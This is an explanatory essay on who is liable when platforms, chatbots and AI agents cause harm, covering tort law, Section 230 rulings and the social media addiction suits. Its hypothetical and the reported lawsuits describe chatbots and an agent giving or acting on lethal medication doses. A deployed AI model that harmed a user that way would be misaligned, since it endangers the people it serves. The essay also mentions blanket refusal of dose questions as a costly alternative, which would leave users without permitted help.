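# Should developers be liable for harms their AI systems recommend or generate?

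## Hosting, recommending, generating and acting: what has to be decided

The law of liability for AI-related harm determines who pays when a computer system stores, promotes, writes or acts on something that injures a person. Several people and companies may have contributed to the injury. An author may have written the harmful words, and an intermediary (a service that carries, stores or displays what other people supply) may have shown them to the victim. A developer (the company that builds or trains an AI system) may have made the software that composed the words, and a deployer (the business that offers the system to others or uses it in its own operations) may have put it into use. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does by both developing and deploying the chatbot ChatGPT. Users sometimes also share the blame.

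HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, a law firm's summary, reports that a 2026 statement on AI harms, drafted by legal experts, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law. The software therefore cannot pay damages itself, and a judge has to trace the harm back to a person or a company.

### One case in five versions

Suppose a woman with chronic back pain takes a common painkiller at several times the safe daily dose, and her liver fails. The dose and the injury are the same in five versions of this case, but the versions differ in how she came to take that dose.

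In version A, a member of a health forum posts that the high dose is harmless. The forum stores the post, and the woman finds it while reading a thread in date order. In version B, the same post is on a social network that runs a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders third-party content (material from someone other than the service) for each user. The system has data on her late-night searches about pain and hopelessness, and it puts the post at the top of her feed, although she has never heard of its author. In version C, she types a question into a search engine, and an AI-written summary above the links repeats the dose from a web page. In version D, she asks a chatbot, which writes the advice itself. In version E, she tells an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, to look after her pain medicine. The agent chooses the dose, orders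 the packs from an online pharmacy and sets reminders on her phone.

| Version | Who supplied the words | Who chose the recipient | Who could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hosted post | The forum member | Nobody; the woman found the thread | The forum member; the forum, after a complaint or a moderator's check |
| B: recommended post | The member who posted it | The network, through its recommender system | The author; the network, by removing the post or by not promoting it to her |
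| C: AI summary | The web page's author, reworded by the search company's model | The woman asked; the search company picked the page and displayed the summary | The page's author; the search company; the model's developer, if separate |
| D: chatbot | The developer's model, in reply to her question | The woman asked | The developer; any separate deployer |
| E: AI agent | The model, in the order and the reminders | The woman handed over the task | The developer; any separate deployer; the pharmacy; the woman, if the agent sought her approval |

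She could also have read the packet, and any defendant would point that out.

Versions A and B contain identical words, but B adds selection and with it amplification, the extra reach that content gains because a recommender system promotes it. Selection is a matter of degree. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), written for members of the US Congress, contrasts Instagram's feed, which prioritizes accounts that the user follows, with TikTok's "For You" page, which shows videos whether or not the user follows anyone. A date-ordered forum involves the least selection, although date order is also a choice that somebody made.

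Version C is harder to classify than the others because a stranger supplied the substance of the summary and a model wrote it. The summary is therefore partly third-party content and partly generated output, which means text, images, audio or code that an AI model composes in response to input.

Version D has close parallels in real lawsuits. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). An earlier suit also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). Both are allegations so far. Version E is also plausible. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner,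 2026) reports that the company Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has taken out malpractice insurance.

### Publisher, distributor and carrier

American judges developed rules on liability for passing on other people's words, mostly in libel cases, long before online feeds existed. The rules varied with how much choice a business had over what it passed on. *47 U.S.C. § 230 and the Publisher/Distributor/Platform Distinction*, a background post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the standard examples.

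A newspaper is a publisher. It chooses which readers' letters to print, and it is liable for a libellous letter in much the same way as for its own articles. That could once mean strict liability, as Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* notes, but the Supreme Court later required proof of some fault in many libel cases. A bookshop is a distributor. Its owner isn't expected to vet every book, and so is liable only for continuing to sell a book after learning, or having reason to know, that it is libellous. A telephone company is a carrier. It is not liable for libel even if it knows that a customer's answering machine plays a libellous message and leaves the line connected, because carriers generally had no right to screen what they carried.

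Early online services did not fit the legal categories of publisher and distributor. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, which hosted discussion boards, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York trial court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy deleted posts it found offensive. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving everything up. Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content provided by others.

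The old groups help only partly with the medicine case. The forum in version A resembles the bookshop. The network in version B is harder to place because it does more than a bookseller, by picking a post for one particular reader, but less than a newspaper editor, since no employee has read the post. The chatbot in version D doesn't pass on anyone else's message, so it is most like the person who wrote the letter. All these rules developed to deal with damage to reputation, and the woman's complaint is about harm to her liver, so she needs other parts of tort law.

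### Fault, defect and cause

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which courts give a remedy, usually money. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury.

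Claimants with physical injuries seldom have trouble showing that the developer owed them a duty of care. According to an essay in Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, and this rule already applies to developers of the most advanced AI. Courts are more reluctant to find a duty when the claimant has lost only money, which would matter in version E if the agent had emptied the woman's bank account without harming her health.

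Breach is harder to prove. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares it with a road accident, where a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making in so large a car. Weil likewise expects a developer that ran all the standard safety tests to usually escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

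Under strict liability, people can be liable for harm however careful they were. Weil's examples are a neighbour who keeps a tiger and a firm that blasts with dynamite, who must each pay for the foreseeable injuries these dangers cause. Product liability is a more familiar form. Someone injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller without proving negligence, but she must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

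A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its maker's own plan. A design defect is a flaw in the plan that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, so every copy has it. The woman in version D might argue that the developer should have built its chatbot to check doses against official limits before answering. Courts often judge such a claim by comparing the product with a safer design that the maker could practicably have used, so the inquiry starts to look like negligence again. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product at all. He agrees with Weil that negligence is the only tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers now.

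Under any of these theories the woman must prove cause in two senses. First, she must prove that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach or the product's defect. If she had already decided on the dose before the post appeared in her feed, her claim in version B fails on this requirement. Second, she must prove proximate cause, meaning that the harm was a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of the conduct. Lawyers have long disagreed about the nature of this second requirement. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes one camp that treats it as an ordinary fact about causes and another that treats it as a moral judgement, better named "responsible cause". The disagreement matters in practice here because in most of the versions another person's choice, often the woman's own, comes between the company's conduct and the injury.

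### Immunity, compensation and supervision

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls tort law "an ambient legal phenomenon", meaning that it applies unless a law provides otherwise. An immunity is such a law. If the forum in version A has one, the woman's claim against it fails even if its moderators were careless, though she may still sue the member who wrote the post. Many countries attach conditions to immunity, such as requiring the service to remove unlawful material once it knows of it. A rule that frees an intermediary from liability for third-party content, with or without such conditions, is usually called a safe harbour.

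Compensation comes after the harm. If the woman sues and wins, the defendant pays for her treatment, lost earnings and pain. The prospect of paying may also make other companies more careful. Alternatively, a legislature can set up a fund that pays injured people quickly without determining who was at fault.

Supervised duties apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. A regulator can require the network in version B to study how its feed affects people in distress and to reduce the risks it finds, and can fine the network if it doesn't. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes such duties on the largest platforms and search engines. However, the woman receives none of the fine, which goes into public funds.

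Legislators can combine these tools. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort claims and no-fault funds with a hybrid, in which developers of AI agents would receive immunity if they accepted outside audits and disclosed how their systems work. How much the public gains from granting this immunity depends on how demanding the audits are.

### The order of the questions

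A judge faced with any of the five versions can work through the same steps.

1. Sort the conduct: did the company host, recommend, generate or act? It may have done more than one of these.
2. Check whether an immunity covers that conduct.
3. If none does, find a claim that fits the injury, such as negligence, product liability or, for a damaged reputation, defamation.
4. Test the proof of fault or defect, and of cause.
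5. Divide responsibility among the author, the user, the intermediary, the deployer and the developer.
6. Where statutes and precedents give no answer, choose a rule.

Immunity comes early in the list because it can end a case before anyone examines how careful the company was. A company lawyer will go through the list before a product launch. Legislators can change the answer at any step.

Hospitals are already arguing over the fifth step. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that health systems and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will take responsibility for AI agents. He said that in most US states the health care provider is still liable. The American Medical Association wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical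 AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the association's latest brief gives physicians, developers and health organisations separate responsibilities.

### Who should pay where the law is open

Many people think a company that builds and profits from a system should pay for the damage the system does. Fairness is one reason, and another is that a company will take more risks if it doesn't have to pay for the resulting harm. The company also knows its system better than any customer or regulator does, and it can insure against losses that would ruin a single patient. Weil would have courts treat developing the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would instead use product law, classifying such models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where someone else has substantially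 altered the model.

Others fear that broad liability will suppress useful speech and tools. A forum that risks a lawsuit over every post about medicine will delete sound advice along with bad, since it gains little from either. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that a rule requiring removal on notice would create pressure to take down too much, especially when wealthy and litigious people complain. Similarly, a chatbot developer could avoid the woman's lawsuit by making its model refuse all questions about doses, but then a parent with a feverish child would get no answer.

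Weil replies that if a system does more good than harm, its customers will pay enough to cover the harm, so liability will hold back only systems whose risks are comparable to their benefits. That works if the developer can collect most of the benefit in its prices. Ramakrishnan doubts that it can, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. A company that is liable for all of the harm but collects only a fraction of the benefit will hold back tools that society would want. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, and therefore wants regulation before release alongside negligence claims afterwards.

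The strength of each argument depends on the conduct. The concern about over-removal is strongest for the forum in version A, which handles a mass of posts it did not write, and much weaker for the agent in version E, whose purchases are hardly speech. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* concludes that one uniform rule for AI will mostly prove unworkable, and that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses and harms. US judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law, and the institute has begun its own project on AI liability. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan as one of the scholars in charge of the project.

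## Checking US immunity: is recommending other people's posts publishing?

In the United States, the first immunity to check is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 to undo the Prodigy ruling. It clearly protects the forum in version A of the painkiller case. The forum only stored a member's post, so the injured woman cannot sue it over what the member wrote. In version B, the network's recommender system also picked the post out for her, and American judges disagree about whether Section 230 covers that.

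### One sentence and three questions

Most cases depend on one sentence of the statute, Section 230(c)(1). It forbids courts to treat any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of material that came from "another information content provider". The first phrase covers practically every website, app and internet company. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online, so a single post can have two providers. A service that helped develop a post therefore cannot avoid liability on the ground that a user typed it.

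Courts break the sentence into three questions. Judge Ryan Nelson (2026), in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, a case about violence in Myanmar, took them from an older suit against Yahoo:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Would the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
3. Did somebody else provide the information?

If the answer to all three is yes, the claim fails. Social media companies plainly run interactive computer services, so lawyers argue about what counts as publishing and who provided the information.

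To decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher, judges look at the duty the company allegedly broke and what it would have had to do to comply. If it would have had to review, edit or take down other people's posts, the claim treats it as a publisher, even if the plaintiff sues for negligence or a defective product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), by contrast, the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. Section 230 did not apply because Snap had made the filter itself and could have withdrawn it without touching anyone's messages.

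The immunity is valuable largely because a judge can dismiss a case on the complaint alone, before the two sides spend years exchanging evidence. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, a New York appeal about a mass shooting, Justice Lindley (2025) wrote that a dismissal after those years of expense would defeat the statute's purpose. This protection weakened in the western states in August 2026, when a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal of immunity. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) objects that services large and small will find it harder to end such lawsuits early.

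### Zeran and the limit set in Roommates.com

Early on, judges interpreted "publisher" broadly. In 1995 somebody posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing, so he sued. His lawyers argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a bookshop, and so was liable once he had complained.

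The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected that argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). The judges reasoned that distributor liability is a form of publisher liability, so Section 230 rules out both. They also feared that a duty to act on complaints would lead services to remove too many posts. Other federal appeals courts have broadly followed the ruling. So the forum in version A keeps its immunity even if its moderators read a warning about the dose and did nothing.

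The main limit comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. The website matched people looking for shared housing. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, choosing from menus that the company had written, and say whom they were willing to live with. Fair-housing groups called this unlawful discrimination. The court refused immunity for the questionnaire and for the search system that used the answers. It held that a service helps to develop content, and so loses its immunity, if it contributes materially to what is allegedly unlawful about it. The company kept its immunity for a blank "Additional Comments" box, although some users had filled it with openly discriminatory demands. (It eventually won the whole case in 2012, when the same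 court decided that the housing laws did not govern the choice of a roommate.)

Helping content spread is therefore not a material contribution. This makes sense for libel, because a false accusation is equally false whether ten people or ten million see it. It fits version B less well, because writing that a high dose is harmless is not ordinarily unlawful in itself. The woman complains that the network recommended the post to someone its own data showed was in pain and without hope, so the alleged wrong is largely the match between post and reader. Most appeals courts have still treated such matching as part of publishing.

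### Front pages and introductions

*Force v. Facebook* (2019) arose from attacks by Hamas in Israel. American victims and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped Hamas by showing its posts to the people most likely to welcome them. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled 2–1 for Facebook. The majority saw no reason why using algorithms to match posts with readers' interests should stop a service from being a publisher. It reasoned that publishers have always arranged material for their audience, and that arranging material is not creating or developing it, even when the audience did not ask for it.

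Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, concerned mostly with the software that suggested friends, groups and events. He wrote that by introducing users to one another, Facebook was "proactively creating networks of people", and that it "strains the English language" to call that publishing somebody else's information. Through such an introduction, a new follower can join an extremist circle before reading any of its members' posts. Katzmann also thought that with every suggestion Facebook conveys a message of its own, that this user will like what is suggested.

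The Fourth Circuit sided with the *Force* majority in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A white supremacist had murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, and the child of one victim alleged that Facebook had radicalised the killer by directing hateful posts to him in pursuit of engagement and profit. The judges compared Facebook's ranking of posts to a newspaper editor's choice of articles for the front page. The comparison is fair as an account of ranking, but every newspaper subscriber gets the same front page. Justice Nowak, who dissented from Lindley's opinion, pointed out that a personalised feed gives some people cooking videos and others white nationalist posts, and that neither group knows what the other is seeing.

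The Supreme Court took up the question once and did not answer it. Relatives of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of their claims. The justices heard the appeal alongside *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding and abetting terrorism. The lower court had not considered Section 230 in *Taamneh*, so the justices could decide that case on the terrorism statute alone.

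In May 2023 the justices ruled unanimously for the companies in *Taamneh*. They held that running a recommender system for billions of users, which handled Islamic State videos like any others, was not the knowing and substantial help that the terrorism statute requires. The complaint in *Gonzalez v. Google* made much the same allegations and would probably fail even without immunity, so the justices sent it back without interpreting Section 230. *Taamneh* is of limited help to the network in version B, because a negligence claim requires only carelessness, not knowing assistance.

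### A recommendation as the platform's own speech

A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The case did not involve Section 230. The justices returned both disputes to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it applies its own standards to decide which posts a feed will show and in what order, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects such choices. The majority did not address feeds that respond solely to how users behave online.

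Less than two months later, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, used *Moody* against a platform. TikTok's "For You" page had shown a ten-year-old girl a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to film themselves being choked until they passed out. She tried it and died, and her mother sued. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the judges reasoned that the company's selection of videos was its own expression under *Moody*. Section 230 protects platforms only from claims over information that somebody else provides, so it did not protect TikTok from a claim over its selection. The judges indicated that the result might have differed if the girl had searched for the video.

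The usual objection is that one act can be both a company's own expression and the publication of another person's words. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter expresses a view about which letters deserve space, but the reader is still the letter's author. The law professor Goldman adds in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that accepting a post and highlighting it are both curation. A rule that removed immunity from one would protect little more than file storage such as Dropbox.

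The objection is strong as a reading of the statute. Removing offensive posts, as Prodigy did, is expressive in *Moody*'s sense. If a service lost its immunity for expression alone, its safest course would again be not to moderate posts at all.

*Anderson* is easier to defend if it covers only claims about the recommendation as a separate message, as Katzmann described it. Even then, TikTok's message that the girl would enjoy the video could hardly have hurt her if the video itself had been harmless. A judge must decide whether a claim that depends on both the recommendation and the video is about TikTok's speech or the user's, and *Moody* does not help answer that question.

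### Doe 1 v. Meta: matching as publishing

In *Doe 1 v. Meta*, decided on 28 April 2026, Ninth Circuit judges gave the most thorough recent defence of the majority view, although they think it is wrong. The claimants are members of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, who lost their homes when soldiers and civilians attacked their villages in Myanmar. They sought at least $150 billion from Meta, mainly for negligence and product liability. According to their complaint, Meta arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook installed, hired too few competent moderators, and used an algorithm that promoted whatever provoked the most reaction.

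Nelson illustrated the theory with two imaginary posts by the same user. The first, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry, gets little attention. The second, a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy, draws furious comments and shares, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more stories like it.

Two of the three design defects that the complaint alleged were Facebook's system of likes, shares and comments, which rewarded hateful posts, and the algorithm that amplified those posts. Nelson, writing for all three judges, treated these two as a single allegation, because the algorithm promotes posts that get reactions, which then get more reactions. Both depended on what users had written. He wrote that under the court's precedents, "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even when the user has not asked for the content.

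Nelson relied mainly on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), which concerned a social site that recommended discussion groups to its users. One user bought heroin from someone he met there and died because it contained fentanyl. The site used machine learning to analyze each user's posts, but the court still classed its recommendations as publishing. As Nelson read the complaint, Facebook's 2009 algorithm was much less tailored, so it could hardly be treated more harshly. The claimants cited *Moody* to argue that the algorithm was Meta's own message, but Nelson answered that the court had already decided otherwise in *Dyroff*.

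Meta had not materially contributed to the posts either. It supplied something like blank text boxes and did not urge anyone to write about the Rohingya. The claimants had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts. They also argued that Myanmar's law should govern, but their own expert could not find any case there about a social media company.

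The remaining defect, that users could not report posts in Burmese, might have given the claimants their best chance. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had let a comparable claim against Twitter go ahead because a company can improve its reporting tools without having to monitor posts. But the Rohingya claimants' lawyers barely mentioned the reporting defect on appeal, and the court ruled that they had given up the argument.

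On 3 November 2026 the same argument succeeded in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a sex-trafficking suit over Instagram. The judges dismissed the claims about algorithms that allegedly connected traffickers with vulnerable users, and about missing age checks and warnings, but let the claimant pursue Meta over the app's reporting tools. In the Ninth Circuit, a service's reporting tools can therefore be easier to sue over than its recommender system.

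### How Berzon and Nelson would narrow it

All three judges in *Doe 1* followed precedent and then called for a larger bench to reconsider it. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit publishing to its traditional activities, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter material. She thinks recommending posts, or connecting users with one another, is closer to the work of a direct marketer, a matchmaker or a recruiter. In her view, a suggestion is the company's own message whether it comes from a personalised system, a simple popularity count or a human being, and she agrees with *Anderson* that Section 230 does not cover it.

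Nelson also wrote a concurrence to his own opinion. He would give "publisher" the meaning it had in 1996, which includes the distinction between publishers and distributors that *Zeran* rejected. He also doubts that a product liability claim treats anyone as a publisher, since the duty to design a safe product does not concern publishing. But he suspects that Facebook is not a "product" and that such claims would fail on their merits.

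Nelson goes less far than Berzon on algorithms. He is mainly concerned about systems that learn each user's habits and companies that promote or bury posts to suit their own views. He thought Facebook's 2009 algorithm was too primitive to be a good test case. Berzon disagreed on the facts, noting that the complaint also described recommendations based on users' interests. *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by practising lawyers, concludes that both judges would deny immunity to modern personalised feeds but differ over simpler ones.

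Berzon's approach would expose platforms to liability even for a list of the day's most popular posts, which is hard to tell apart from a front page. Goldman objects that promotion has always been central to publishing, since book publishers promote the books they print rather than leaving them in a warehouse. Nelson's line is closer to what troubles people about recommender systems, but nearly every feed is personalised to some degree, and he does not say how much is too much. He also concedes that whether a feed is speech under the First Amendment is a separate question from whether it is the platform's own content under Section 230, which is the main point *Anderson*'s critics make.

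Goldman also objects to the court's procedure. The trial judge had dismissed the Rohingya suit because it was filed too late, without mentioning Section 230, and the appeals judges could have ruled on the deadline alone.

### The Buffalo cases

New York's courts heard many of the same arguments in suits over the shooting at a Buffalo supermarket on 14 May 2022, in which a teenager killed ten Black people and wounded three others. He believed in the "great replacement" theory, which holds that someone is deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants and people of colour. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit, Amazon and several other companies, alleging that the platforms were defective products that had addicted the gunman and fed him racist material. In March 2024, a trial judge allowed the suits to continue.

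On 25 July 2025 an intermediate appeals court dismissed the claims by three votes to two. Lindley, for the majority, followed *Force* and *M.P.* and declined to follow *Anderson*. He argued that if recommending a post turned it into the platform's own speech, every platform with such an algorithm would be liable for every libel its users posted. That overstates the liability, because a claimant who gets past an immunity must still prove the rest of the case. His answer to the addiction theory is more convincing. He wrote that nobody could plausibly allege that the gunman would have murdered anyone if he had been addicted to cat videos.

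Lindley added a second defence, that Section 230 protects a recommendation if it is third-party content and the First Amendment protects it if it is the platform's own speech. He called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on *Anderson*, because TikTok did not raise the First Amendment in that case and other platforms will.

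Nowak's dissent argued against both defences. Notifications in the middle of the night, weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account keep young users hooked whatever they are looking at, so a claim about these features need not concern anyone's posts. As for the First Amendment, *Moody* was about states that forced platforms to carry speech, which is very different from an injured person's suit over a dangerous product. Nowak warned that, by the majority's logic, a doctor who failed to explain the risks of a treatment could also plead free speech.

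The families appealed to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, which listed five issues for argument in September 2026, including Section 230, the First Amendment and whether platforms are products at all. Its decision of 23 November left most of them open. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the judges upheld the dismissals by four votes to three. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on proximate cause, holding that the families had not shown the shooting to be "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how these companies designed and ran their platforms.

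Goldman (2026) reports in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority opinion is unsigned and only six paragraphs long. The majority applied Section 230 to Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the complaints didn't specify which features of those services were addictive. The dissenters agreed that the claims against at least Twitch, Discord and 4chan should fail.

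Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote. She agreed with Judge Jenny Rivera's dissent, which two other judges joined, that the families had properly alleged a wrongfully addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. But Halligan thought the design could not reasonably have been foreseen to result in a massacre that the gunman had researched and planned in detail. On Section 230, she wrote that New York's leading precedent, which protects "traditional editorial functions", does little to show whether what modern platforms do counts as such a function.

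In a footnote, the majority limits its ruling on cause to the facts of the case, in which the platforms allegedly harmed the gunman and he then harmed others. The ruling therefore doesn't block suits by users who were themselves hurt, such as the addictive-design cases that have begun to reach verdicts. The woman in version B is also such a user, so a New York court could not reject her claim simply by citing the Buffalo decision, though it would have to consider her own choice to take the pills.

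### A position in between

The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) summarises a brief that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in the Buffalo appeal. The institute fears that excluding all recommendation algorithms from Section 230 would devastate online speech. It proposes that platforms keep their immunity for recommending posts unless they materially contribute to the alleged illegality in a way that goes beyond amplification. Under this approach, platforms could still face claims over design and engineering decisions that cause harm and are separable from publishing.

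This in effect applies the *Roommates.com* test to feeds, and it avoids *Anderson*'s main weakness because a platform could curate without losing its protection. Sorting individual features would be the hard part. Autoplay, for example, is an engineering decision that keeps people watching, but it is also a way of choosing which video comes next.

The competing rules would treat the two painkiller cases as follows.

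| Rule | Forum in version A | Network in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching is publishing (*Force*, *M.P.*, the holding in *Doe 1*) | Immune | Immune |
| A recommendation is the platform's own speech (*Anderson*) | Probably immune, as it recommended nothing | Not immune for the recommendation |
| Publishing excludes all recommending (Berzon) | Immune | Not immune |
| "Publisher" has its 1996 meaning (Nelson) | Immune, but perhaps not after a complaint | Not immune, as the feed is personalised |
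| Amplification alone is immune (Knight Institute) | Immune | Immune, unless the network added something, such as a label vouching for the advice |

If the network is not immune, the woman's claim can proceed, but she would still have to prove fault or a defect, prove causation, and overcome any First Amendment defence.

### Who could change the rule

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit must follow earlier panels, so only a larger bench, the Supreme Court or Congress can undo the holding in *Doe 1*. In May 2026 the Rohingya claimants asked for a rehearing before 11 judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request, according to a June report by Curley (2026), *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling. The judges in the November trafficking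 case still cited *Doe 1* and rejected the argument that *Moody* had overruled *Dyroff*. The November decision is not binding precedent, but it suggests that trial judges in the western states should expect no change for now.

The claimants have unusual support, since every judge who heard their appeal wants the precedents revisited. But Nelson said their case was the wrong one for doing that, and the missed deadline gives the other judges a reason to wait for a different case.

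Earlier requests for rehearing have failed, sometimes narrowly. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gonzalez v. Google* (2022), Berzon and a colleague voted to rehear the case, but a majority of the court did not. The Fifth Circuit (2023), which covers Texas, voted eight to seven not to rehear a suit against Snapchat's owner by a boy whose teacher had sexually abused him. The Supreme Court has more reason to step in than in 2023, because the Third Circuit now openly disagrees with the Second, Fourth and Ninth.

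Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute. In November 2025 Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act. It would require large social media companies to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable bodily injury or death, and would let injured people sue companies that don't. Courts were still applying the 1996 wording in November 2026. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

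## Suing over design instead of content: the social media addiction cases

Most federal appeals courts treat recommending posts as publishing, so lawyers for injured users have looked for features of an app they can challenge without blaming anyone's posts. They argue that a company must design its app with reasonable care, and that this duty is separate from publishing. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of the argument in the Snapchat speed-filter case, and in 2026 juries and state high courts applied similar reasoning to Instagram and YouTube.

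### The speed filter

The young men in *Lemmon v. Snap* died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which let users show how fast they were moving on a photo or video. Their parents alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this from news reports and earlier crashes.

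A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2021. It reasoned that Snap's duty as a manufacturer was separate from any duty as a publisher, since the danger arose whether or not anyone sent the picture. The court added in a footnote that the parents could not have held Snap liable for showing their sons other users' pictures of speeding, even if those pictures had encouraged them to speed.

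This case was easy in one respect, because Snap had supplied everything that the parents blamed for the crash. A claim over Meta's endless feed is harder, because Meta built the scrolling feature but other users supply nearly all of the content.

### Sorting the features one by one

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube for allegedly addicting children. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland manages the federal suits together, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles manages the California state cases.

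The companies wanted Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the federal claims as a whole. In November 2023, she instead considered each alleged defect separately and asked whether a company could fix it without changing how it published other people's posts.

| Alleged defect | Could the claim proceed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Yes | The company can improve them and still show the same posts |
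| No tool for users to limit their own time | Yes | The user, not the company, would decide when to stop |
| Obstacles to deleting an account or reporting abuse | Yes | Repairing them need not alter any post |
| Filters that change a person's appearance | Yes | The company makes the filters, as Snap did |
| An endless feed; no default time limits or night-time blocks | No, under Section 230 | The company would have to publish fewer posts, or at other hours |
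| Algorithms that promote compulsive use; suggesting children's accounts to adults | No, under Section 230 | Choosing what to show to whom is publishing |
| Badly timed notifications | No | Section 230 covers those about users' posts; the First Amendment covers the company's own |

The method can lead to different results for features that look almost identical to a parent. A family could sue over an app's failure to let a teenager set her own daily limit, but not over the company's failure to set one for her. Gonzalez Rogers later let plaintiffs argue that companies should have warned users even about features on the barred list, because a company can warn users without changing the feature.

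Kuhl had reached a different result a month earlier. She dismissed the product liability claims because she did not consider the apps products, but she allowed negligence claims to proceed. In her view, the plaintiffs alleged that features such as endless scrolling harmed children regardless of which posts they saw. She focused on what had caused the injury, while Gonzalez Rogers had focused on what a company would have to change. As a result, endless scrolling could not be treated as a design defect in the federal cases, but a Los Angeles jury could hear about it.

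### The verdicts in Los Angeles and Santa Fe

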